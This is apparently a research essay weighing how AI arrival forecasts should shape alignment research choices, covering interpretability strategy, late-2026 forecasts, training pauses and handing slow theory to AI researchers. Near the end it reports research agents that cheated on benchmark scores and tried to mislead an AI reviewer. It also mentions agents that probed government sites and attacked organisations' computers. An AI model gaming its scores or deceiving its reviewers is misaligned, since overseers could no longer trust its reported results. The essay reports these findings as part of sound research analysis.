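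0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 1.2q

The quick project beats the fifteen-year programme, which scores 2.4, if q is below 50%. It beats the narrower theory, which scores 2.8, only if q is below about 17%, and few people could be that confident about the technology of the 2040s. So the transfer argument gives her a reason to prefer the quick project to the full programme, but a much weaker reason to prefer it to theory that produces tools early.

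Some findings do still apply after a change of architecture. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the discovery of induction heads with improving state-space models. Induction heads are components of transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, that continue patterns from earlier in a text. State-space models process text differently, but their designers could still use what others had learned about transformers. This is encouraging evidence, but the knowledge helped people build a more capable system. It is harder to make a monitor that keeps working inside a system the monitor's designers never saw.

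Greenblatt also expects work focused on short timelines to do little harm if AI arrives late, though he thinks people should still watch for harms. Urgency can be dangerous because an AI company that believes powerful AI is coming soon whatever it does may decide to stay at the frontier to make the technology safe. Its work there may then make powerful AI arrive sooner.

### The dispute over interpretability

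In December 2025, interpretability researchers argued in public about a similar choice. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that over the past year they had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. Nanda had told Rob Wiblin, in an interview recorded that July, that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead. In a companion post, the team argued that researchers could have a significant impact without a near-complete understanding of networks.

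Under the Google DeepMind team's new approach, researchers start from a problem that matters for making AGI go well, such as finding hidden goals in a future model. They choose a task on present models that tracks progress on that problem, and they try the simplest methods first. The team's main example was the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find the direction in which to alter the model's activity, and sparse autoencoders did no better despite years of work on them. When researchers explore more freely, the Google DeepMind team advises them to stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that would test their findings.

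Their argument depends only partly on timelines. They want their work to be useful within about ten years, and especially within two to five, because they think the scenarios where AGI arrives that soon are the most important to influence. They also expect current models to be better stand-ins for the dangerous systems in those scenarios. But they would want frequent feedback even if AGI were twenty years away, because they think long-term progress usually comes through shorter steps.

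The Google DeepMind researchers' other reasons have little to do with when AGI arrives. Progress on fully reverse-engineering networks had been disappointing. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, and networks often compensated when researchers disabled a component, which made it hard to tell what the component had been doing. Current models had also begun to show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they were being tested. If the Google DeepMind researchers learned that AGI would arrive in 2045, they would probably feel somewhat less urgency but still use most of the same methods.

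A few days later, Leo Gao of OpenAI, writing in a personal capacity, defended the original goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He gave two main reasons for trying to understand networks fully, but gave no timeline. Full understanding could settle questions that a model's behaviour leaves open, such as whether it is scheming. And since AGI will probably look very different from current models, researchers need knowledge that still applies when the technology changes.

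Gao also denied that ambitious work lacks feedback. In 2022, researchers had explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, which together had over 1,500 channels. His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He noted that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team trains new models to be easier to understand, while the earlier researchers worked on an existing one. Every current technique still scores zero on the most demanding tests anyone has devised.

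His argument from changing technology directly challenges the transfer claim, and some of his critics accept part of it. One commenter thought humans could never fully understand an AI system, but agreed that many of the ambitious research directions were more likely to apply to very different systems. Google DeepMind's researchers answer that it is hard to know in advance what will transfer, and that much existing interpretability work doesn't transfer well anyway. They suggest studying features that have stayed relevant across several architectures, such as superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

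Timelines matter to the ambitious programme because it has to finish before people need it. A supporter commenting on Gao's post thought the programme might still succeed in time, partly because timelines were plausibly longer than a few years and partly because AI might do much of the work. He would call a line of research promising if it could lead somewhere after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. In *On Optimism for Interpretability*, Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the field, also treats the open question as whether the tools will arrive before superintelligent models are in wide use, and it believes they can.

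The ambitious programme would suffer more from news that AI will arrive early than the pragmatic one would from news that it will arrive late. Gao thinks the field could get to a fully interpretable GPT-1, a small language model OpenAI released in 2018. Someone planning for AI to arrive in spring 2029 has about two and a half years to reach that goal and then extend the methods to far larger models.

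## The case for spreading work across all timelines

In *Broad timelines*, Ord objects to planning for any single date, whether spring 2029 or 2045. Well-informed people disagree about when transformative AI will arrive. A researcher who settles on a narrow range of years has to assume that she sees the matter more clearly than those who disagree with her. If they are her equals, she will be the mistaken one about half the time. They also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all the evidence they rely on.

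He also argues that the experts' own timelines are wide. Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early, and in the forecast Ord discusses, his most likely year for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord divided this forecast by American presidential term, which gave a 28% chance of arrival before the present term ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. On this forecast, someone who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of being wrong.

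Ord's own forecast is even wider, with a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval from three to a hundred years. He doesn't think this uncertainty lets people plan around whichever credible date they prefer. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. He also doesn't think people can wait for the uncertainty to resolve, because by then only crude responses will be possible.

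The argument from disagreement is weaker if some forecasters are more reliable than others. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the past 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. This is some reason to listen more to people who expect AI early. But 18 months of progress is a limited test, since someone can predict the pace of progress correctly and still misjudge how much more is needed. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters. All five had shortened their estimates in recent years, and the reviewers considered none of them especially reliable.

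### Where forecasts stand in late 2026

The shortest forecasts have moved a long way since Ord wrote. Kokotajlo works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median forecast for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The group shortened its timelines only slightly in the summer.

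On 5 November, the research group METR published an investigation of Anthropic. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's AI was improving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because AI models were helping with the research. Even people with short timelines had expected less. Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi's newsletter post about the investigation, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

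Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised the AI Futures Project's forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately and substantially slows development. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest among them, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

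Other people have reasons to shift their views less. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warned of possible modelling errors. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of the acceleration they now infer below 4%, even in their most aggressive model-based forecast. A model that missed by that much deserves less trust, although it erred by predicting too little acceleration.

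Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to reach a different conclusion. He found that between June and October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario or extrapolations from METR's benchmark would predict. He used little or no data from Anthropic, which hasn't released the same detail. He and METR could both be right, because METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests and he looked at messier work. If automating AI research depends mainly on the messier work, 2027 is probably too early to expect it.

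At the other end, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the results of a survey from last spring. The median expert put an 80% chance on most of the panel agreeing before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happened, expected it by 2050. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's date for the first general AI system was October 2032 when it was last checked in July. These forecasts concern different events:

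| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November | AI researchers alone are worth more to a company than the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | One system passes a set of tests that includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |
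| Ord, March | AI could take over if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring | Most of the panel agrees that a commercially available system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

The 2027 and 2050 dates are therefore far apart partly because they refer to different milestones. A company could replace its own researchers years before AI outperformed strong professionals in every desk job, and a panel might take even longer to agree that it had. The institute's panel also answered before METR published. The first row may matter most for anyone planning around the point of no return. Lifland worries that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months.

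### How fast the discount grows

Ord illustrates the cost of slow work with a book. He allows about five years to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and let it have an effect. He sees a 1-in-5 chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so the book keeps 80% of the value he would otherwise have expected:

share of value kept = 1 − probability that AI arrives before the work takes effect

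This treats the book as worthless if AI arrives a day too early and fully valuable if it arrives a day later. The first assumption may undervalue slow work, since even a late book could be worth something. The second overvalues it, because a book needs time to influence people after it reaches them.

The next table repeats the calculation for other projects and forecasts, rounded to the nearest five percentage points. Ord's figures for ten and fifteen years are interpolated from his median and 80% interval. The Forecasting Research Institute's numbers imply about a 40% chance by 2050, which the table converts to a constant yearly chance. For the AI Futures Project, the table uses a 50% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028, the middle of the group's range. It spreads the rest over later years in the same proportions as Kokotajlo's earlier forecast.

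| Forecast | Takes effect in 2 years | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring | 95% | 90% | 80% | 75% |
| Ord, March | 95% | 80% | 55% | 45% |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord read him in March | 80% | 45% | 25% | 20% |
| AI Futures Project, November | 45% | 25% | 15% | 10% |

On the November forecast, a fifteen-year programme loses about nine tenths of its value. But more than half of that loss comes in the first two years, so a two-year project also loses much of its value. The researcher with two offers therefore needs to compare them. To match the two-year project, the fifteen-year programme would have to do about 1.3 times as much good, if finished in time, on the institute's numbers, about twice as much on Ord's, and more than four times as much on the AI Futures Project's.

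Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. On his own forecast, the slow option would need to be only about 1.2 to 1.7 times as good as a two-year alternative to stay ahead. On the November forecast, it would need to be 1.8 to 3 times as good, which some slow projects would still be. The guess is plausible, but he offers no data on how people's options compare. He also notes that safety and governance are more neglected now than they will be later, which favours direct work now and can matter more than the risk of finishing late.

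A researcher can average the forecasts in the table, which Ord suggests is a reasonable approach when experts disagree. Suppose she gives half her weight to the AI Futures Project's November forecast and a quarter each to Ord's and the institute's. A ten-year project then keeps about 41% of its value, compared with 15% on the November forecast alone. Over four fifths of that 41% comes from the two slower forecasts. So even someone who mostly trusts the forecast of very early AI should plan for a substantial chance that it arrives late, unless she is almost certain that the other forecasts are wrong.

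### What the 2026 pauses change

The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so anyone who expects one should put more probability on later dates than the forecast does. AI companies stopped some work this year. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its training and a hold on its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government sites.

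These pauses seem to have been short. News reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) show that OpenAI was training its frontier models again by late October, now without internet access. Zvi's *AI #196* notes that OpenAI had released two new models by Thanksgiving. METR also reached its conclusion about Anthropic after the company had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

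A pause would have to last years to help slow research much. If a pause delays AI by d years and safety researchers keep working, a project that needs n years has the same chance of finishing in time as one that needs n − d years would have had without the pause. On the November forecast, a delay of a few weeks does almost nothing for a ten-year project, while a five-year delay raises the share of value the project keeps from 15% to 25%. If the researcher sees only a 30% chance of a five-year delay, the share rises to 18%. If she sees a 30% chance of an agreement that holds AI back for at least ten years, it rises to about 40%.

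Calls to pace development fall in between. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to coordinate on the speed of progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that frontier development needed pacing. If METR is right, halving Anthropic's present speed would only return it to roughly its earlier rate. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that before METR's investigation, Lifland's median forecast for the superhuman AI researcher was around 2030. Pacing on that scale might therefore add two or three years, which would help a five-year project much more than a fifteen-year one.

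So far, the pauses and calls justify only a small shift towards later dates. They show that companies will sometimes stop training when an incident alarms them, and alarm over short timelines could lead to a longer halt. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. In November, OpenAI proposed a measure that companies could use to track one another's pace, but it would not be a binding limit.

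### Hedging and the community's portfolio

Ord recommends hedging against AI arriving early by giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would warrant, because that is when we will be least prepared. Investors who hedge usually accept a lower expected return in exchange for less risk, but Ord's hedge would also increase the expected good if work has more leverage when AI arrives early.

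He means the combined work of everyone trying to make the arrival of AI go well. One person can specialise while the field as a whole prepares for many possible arrival dates.

The earlier rule for dividing a field helps to distinguish hedging from betting. If there is a 20% chance of arrival within five years, as Ord estimates, and each doubling of effort does twice as much good on short timelines as on longer ones, the field should put a third of its researchers on short timelines, which is a substantial hedge. To justify putting 90% of them there, each doubling would have to do 36 times as much good. For someone who gives short timelines an 80% chance, it would only have to do 2.25 times as much. Whether the 90% allocation seems sensible or reckless can therefore depend on how likely someone thinks short timelines are.

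Ord wants governments, civil society and academics to hedge more than they do. He thinks the people who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly, and suspects that some may have gone from hedging to betting on early arrival, because he sees many more pleas for work aimed at very short timelines than for work aimed at long ones. He admits he doesn't know what the whole portfolio of work contains.

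The mood he describes is real. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) reported that timelines felt "uncomfortably short" across a large AI conference in October. But people can talk constantly about 2027 while working on projects that will mature in 2035. Testing Ord's suspicion would require counting researchers and money by when the work is likely to produce results.

Ord thinks the community probably underrates work that needs five years or more, such as foundational research, starting organisations, training students, changing careers and rising through a government department. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he didn't know what Allan Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show how much slow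 projects can grow, but he chose them knowing that they had succeeded, and many new fields never grow.

Planning for AI to arrive late also changes how people should do the work. Since the leading companies, the geopolitical balance and the technology may have changed by then, Ord would rely less on plans tailored to present conditions. He would also be less willing to compromise his values to please whoever is in power now, or to make claims that would discredit the field if AI arrived late.

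One commenter on the essay agreed that timelines should be broad but denied that the community was hedging well against AI arriving early. The commenter thought too many people were trying to solve alignment and too few were trying to lengthen timelines, even though alignment is less likely to be solved in time if AI arrives soon. Many others were researching problems besides alignment, assuming they had plenty of time. The commenter had seen almost no research reports on how to solve those problems if AI arrived early, and knew of no better answer than pausing AI.

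Ord and the commenter could both be right, because the field might direct most of its attention to early arrival while doing little that would help if it happened. The commenter's remedy would also help slow research considerably. On the November forecast, a ten-year project currently keeps 15% of its value, and raising the chance of a ten-year halt by ten percentage points would increase that to 23.5%.

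Zvi, whose timelines are much shorter than Ord's, also wants people to prepare for both early and late arrival. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it assumes everything will happen in 2027 and has no fallback. Few single projects could prepare for both cases, but a field could do so by running the two-year monitoring project and the fifteen-year theory work at the same time, while other people campaign for a pause.

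## The case that slow research pays off even if timelines are short

On the AI Futures Project's November forecast, a fifteen-year programme keeps only about a tenth of its value. That figure treats the programme as worthless if AI arrives before it ends. In April 2025, Nesov argued that unfinished research could still be useful:

1. AI systems may become able to do alignment research before people finish the slow programmes.
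2. People will be able to direct these systems only towards lines of research that somebody has already made understandable.
3. The better people understand a line of research, the better they can direct AI along it.
4. Partial progress on a slow programme therefore makes it likelier that AI will take it up and turn it into something practical.

If people had no half-finished programmes to give the AI, they would have to rely more on its judgement about what to research. Nesov thinks even progress made in the last few months before takeoff could help.

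Nesov argues that slow research can pay off even if AI arrives before the research has matured. His argument doesn't depend on late arrival being at all likely. The case for acting as if timelines are long assumed that such research pays off only if it matures first, so his argument also removes much of the reason to give long timelines extra weight. A researcher who expects AI in 2030 could choose to work on agent foundations for the good that work would do then.

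If the unfinished theory were worth a tenth of the finished one, the fifteen-year programme would keep 19% of its value on the November forecast, compared with 10% if unfinished work were worth nothing. David Manheim agreed with Nesov in the comments and added that superintelligence might still be far away when an early form of AGI arrives, and that aligning the early form might not solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. In that case, AI systems could have years to continue the theory while people still needed it.

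### Who would direct the AI researchers

Nikola Jurkovic pointed out in the top-rated reply to Nesov that the AI researchers would have to pursue the work. Either the leaders of an AI company would have to choose it, or they would have to let AI agents decide and the agents would have to choose it. If the leaders didn't respect a line of research, he thought, their agents would probably never take it up, and the human work would be wasted. He allowed that the agents might see its value themselves and persuade the leaders.

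Wentworth replied that company leaders would matter much less, because no company stays far ahead for long. If even one leading company keeps selling access to its models, outside researchers can use them for their own research. He thought theorists should learn to use AI researchers well instead of trying to win over executives. Many mathematicians already work with AI. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI use in August 2026, up from 4% in April.

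Lucas Teixeira objected that companies have far more computing power than outsiders. He expected that once AI could automate research, companies would use much of that power for their own projects and outsiders would be unable to compete. Wentworth doubted that computing power would be the bottleneck for alignment research. Thane Ruthenis was more worried that companies would stop offering their best models to the public, either because the models had become too dangerous or because the companies could earn more by using them in-house. He added that if progress sped up, a model ninety days out of date might be as far behind the newest one as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4.

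OpenAI's recent work in mathematics supports Wentworth on computing power and Ruthenis on access. In October, the company published hundreds of results from a model it hadn't released. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result in *On mass-produced math*. A university department could afford that, but in late November it still couldn't use the model. OpenAI does offer 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, so an outside theorist can use a strong model, though not the strongest.

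Some theoretical results may also need much more computing power than average. The Hindustan Times article *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars' worth of computing power on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems with a $1 million prize each.

### Flawed theory and untrustworthy AI

Another commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, worried that agent foundations might be heading in the wrong direction. If so, AI systems that started from its flawed theory could entrench the mistakes. He suggested giving these systems less but better guidance, perhaps about research methods and how to verify results.

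But an AI that starts with no theory has to choose a direction itself, and it may also choose wrongly. A theorist can reduce the risk of the AI entrenching a mistaken theory by recording which assumptions she doubts and what would show that her approach had failed. People could then tell the AI to look for flaws in the theory before extending it.

A commenter called Haiku thought the plan was hopeless because the AI would be misaligned and would accept correction less readily as it became more powerful. Kabir Kumar similarly objected that Nesov was assuming an AI could help enormously with research without being very agentic. Someone replied that current systems weren't very agentic. That was fair in April 2025, but it is a much weaker answer after a year in which agents attacked real organisations' computers.

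A better answer is that people can sometimes check a result without trusting whoever produced it. One commenter concluded that if AI assistance is close, the most important things to prepare are a framework for verifying an approach and evidence about whether it will work. Checking the AI itself is harder. In its review of this year's cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release hadn't led it to expect such severe misalignment. If companies can't reliably tell which models to trust, the safest research to hand off to AI is research whose results people can check independently.

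### What the researcher would give up

Charbel-Raphaël also objected that deep theory takes time away from work on current AI systems or on government policy. He guessed that short timelines make slow research about ten times less useful. He suspected that theorists might like Nesov's argument because it justifies what they already do, but the argument could be right or wrong either way.

How much the researcher gives up depends on what else she could do. The next table shows her three plans again, under three assumptions about what her unfinished fifteen-year programme is worth if AI arrives in 2030: nothing, a tenth, or a third of the 6 units it would be worth if finished in time.

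| Chance that AI arrives in 2030 | Two-year project | Narrower theory with early tools | Programme, unfinished theory worth nothing | Programme, worth a tenth | Programme, worth a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.20 | 2.80 | 2.40 | 2.76 | 3.60 |
| 90% | 2.80 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.14 | 2.40 |

With her original odds, Charbel-Raphaël's factor of ten makes the programme nearly equal in value to the narrower theory. If she puts 90% on 2030, the unfinished theory has to be worth more than two fifths of the finished one to beat the two-year project, so even a third isn't enough. The prospect of a handoff is therefore most likely to change the decision of someone who already thinks late arrival is fairly likely. The table also favours the programme, because it leaves out that AI could continue the narrower theory too.

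She can estimate the value of her unfinished work by multiplying four numbers:

- the chance that AI can do this kind of research before the point of no return
- the chance that somebody directs it to her theory
- the chance that people can tell whether its results are right
- the share of the final value that AI wouldn't have produced without her head start.

If each number is 50%, the unfinished theory is worth about a sixteenth of the finished one. If each is 75%, it is worth almost a third. The head start is easy to overlook, but if AI could reinvent the whole subject in a week, her four years of work would add very little. Knight Lee raised this problem in the comments for very ambitious ideas, which might need an AI so powerful that early human progress would hardly matter. The argument works best if there is a period when AI is good enough to continue a theory people have started but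 not to develop it without them.

Nesov's argument supports only the claim that slow research keeps some value if timelines are short, which is weaker than his title's claim that short timelines don't devalue it. How much value it keeps depends heavily on what AIs can do as researchers.

### Alignment research with a clear score

AI systems can already do some alignment research very well. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents that looked for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. For each of ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

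A separate program scored every method on three to five benchmarks and rejected any method that clearly made the model less capable. The agents never saw the test questions. The researchers also kept one benchmark secret to see whether improvements carried over to an unfamiliar test.

They carried over for all ten failures, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. These ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20%, according to Anthropic's summary.

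This comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. It is still good evidence that AI can quickly find useful methods when there is a reliable score to improve. In April, Anthropic had reported that agents also outperformed people at training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, another task with a clear score.

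Chen and colleagues report one result that seems to count against Nesov. They compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. But the agents in both groups had read the same published research, and a slow programme's partial results would reach them mainly in that form. When the researchers removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. This is weak evidence, because they ran each version only once.

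The agents also followed the literature closely. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, from a 2023 paper. This supports Nesov's claim that existing work shapes what AI researchers pursue, but it also supports Charbel-Raphaël's worry about entrenching mistakes. On two of the other failures, the agents switched approaches when something else scored better. A theory of agency has no such score, so a mistake in it could survive much longer.

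The researchers confirmed that agents cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by rerunning a method in the hope of a lucky score. In eight cases, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plans. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that their results may not apply to open-ended research that is hard to supervise, where they would have no trusted benchmark to catch a bad method.

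### Research that needs judgement

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse on questions without a score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents try to answer the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional credit to spend on experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if they were conference submissions. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

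The agents started with ideas much like those of the original authors. They tested them on small datasets they had picked by hand or made up, and presented weak negative results as real findings. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

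Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. A further run of one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better.

The same Claude model succeeded at the benchmark task, so a general lack of ability doesn't explain these failures. The most obvious difference between the two studies' set-ups is that nobody could give the agents in the second study a reliable number to improve. Agent foundations is more like the second study, because its researchers have to notice when a definition doesn't capture what they care about and then think of a better one. An agent that responds to a failing approach by adding caveats could spend months extending a bad theory.

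### What the mathematics manuscripts add

Much of agent foundations consists of definitions and proofs, so OpenAI's work in mathematics is in some ways a closer comparison. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts about 372 problems. OpenAI had given its model roughly 4,000 problems, so about 9% led to a published result. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27%.

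Only 78 of the model's 372 results were counterexamples, which can be easier to find than a proof of a general claim. But OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others.

About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This greatly reduces the need to trust the AI, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done this for the October results. OpenAI's September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, had a related problem. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof didn't match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thought the Lean version probably solved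 the problem, but by a different argument.

Some of the manuscripts are also very hard to read. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who couldn't follow the solution to one of his favourite problems. This could cancel much of the gain in speed in research with a lot of serial depth, where people have to understand one result before they can define the next problem. If a proof takes three hours to find but six months to understand, work on the next problem is still delayed by six months.

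It is less clear whether the model can find its own good problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the more specific questions, and suggested that the model had posed them. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, AI may be closer to choosing its own research directions than Kirgis and colleagues' study suggests. But it is still easier to choose an interesting mathematical question than to choose a definition that correctly describes a dangerous AI system.

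Kosoy's agenda involves both proving theorems and choosing the definitions they rely on. A model like OpenAI's might soon take over proving performance guarantees for new families of learning problems, if it can't already. Deciding whether infra-Bayesianism is the right way to describe the agents people should worry about is harder to hand over to AI, because a computer could check every line of a proof about the wrong kind of agent without revealing the mistake. So AI may soon finish many of the proofs in conceptual alignment research, while people still have to supply most of the definitions and judge whether they fit.

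### How to prepare slow research for a handoff

If the researcher expects AI to take over her programme in 2030, she should change her plan for the first four years and spend more of them on definitions and a list of precise open problems. For each problem, she could write down what would count as a solution or a counterexample, and why the answer matters for alignment. She should also record which approaches failed and why, since the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study were bad at getting out of dead ends.

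An alignment researcher should make her results easy to check. She could write the main definitions in Lean and add simple examples where everyone agrees on the right answer. If a definition gives the wrong answer on one of these examples, people can reject it before AI builds hundreds of proofs on it.

Jurkovic recommended delaying projects that need a lot of engineering until engineering takes much less effort, and the agents' success at engineering in both studies of AI research supports him. Delaying long but routine proofs now seems reasonable too. But he also noted that such engineering projects can be good at convincing other people, so a small demonstration may be worth building early. Slow data collection shouldn't wait. One commenter gave the example of research on ageing, where AI would need to learn from years of observation that it can't speed up.

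Somebody will also have to choose her theory and supervise the agents working on it. Jurkovic advised theorists to build credibility and good relations with AI companies, which may want human experts to manage large numbers of agents. If Wentworth is right about access, she could supervise the agents herself from outside the companies, and would do better to practise on today's models. Either way, she should publish a clear account of the programme, because both people and AI systems will need to understand it.

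Most of this would still be useful if AI arrived in 2045. A fifteen-year programme needs sound definitions and a good list of problems, so she would lose little by working on them first. Postponing the proofs is riskier, because theorists often discover that a definition is wrong by trying to prove something with it. She should keep doing the proofs that test her definitions and leave the ones that only extend them.

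## How much other effort each timeline will receive

The neglectedness argument for short timelines depends on how much work everyone else will do before each deadline. Cotton-Barratt modeled that argument in 2015, and the model is simple enough to rebuild and update.

### What an extra year of work adds

Suppose that solving alignment takes between 1,000 and 1 million researcher-years, and that the true figure is equally likely to fall between 1,000 and 10,000, between 10,000 and 100,000, or between 100,000 and 1 million. The field then has a one-in-three chance of success if it puts in 10,000 researcher-years and a two-in-three chance if it puts in 100,000. Each doubling of effort adds about ten percentage points to the chance of success.

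If a is the lowest possible difficulty, b is the highest, and r is the total effort the problem receives, then for any r between a and b

chance of success = ln(r/a) ÷ ln(b/a)

One more unit of effort raises this chance by about 1 ÷ (r × ln(b/a)), so its value is proportional to 1/r. After 10,000 researcher-years, another one raises the chance of success by about 1 in 69,000. After 100,000, it raises the chance by only about 1 in 690,000. (The logistic success curve would give different results.)

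Cotton-Barratt applied this to two versions of the alignment problem. In S, roughly human-level AI arrives "soon", within 20 years of 2015. In L it arrives "later", 20 to 70 years after 2015. He left out still later arrival because he thought current work would matter less there. The value of extra work on S, relative to extra work on L, is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

- v is the expected value of one more unit of work on that problem.
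- p is the probability that people will face that version of the problem.
- n is how relevant present work is to it, allowing for nearsightedness.
- r is the total effort it will receive before its deadline if it turns out to be the real one. This includes past and future work, weighted by relevance.

The effort ratio has L in the numerator because an extra unit of effort adds less to the problem that gets more effort. The width of the difficulty range, ln(b/a), cancels if it is the same for both problems. Even if one range spanned six orders of magnitude and the other three, the result would change only by a factor of two, so the simple version omits it.

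### The estimates from 2015

To get numbers, he asked researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute where he worked. Eight gave a probability ratio after discussing it, and there were five estimates, made without discussion, for each of the other inputs. The medians gave

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

So extra work aimed at early AI looked about three times as valuable as extra work aimed at late AI, even though early arrival was less than a quarter as likely. In the next table, one input changes at a time and the other two stay at their medians.

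| Input | Lowest estimate | Median | Highest estimate | Result with lowest | Result with highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, p(S)/p(L) | 0.17 | 0.22 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 26 |
| Relevance, n(S)/n(L) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Total effort, r(L)/r(S) | 1.4 | 10 | 30 | 0.46 | 9.9 |

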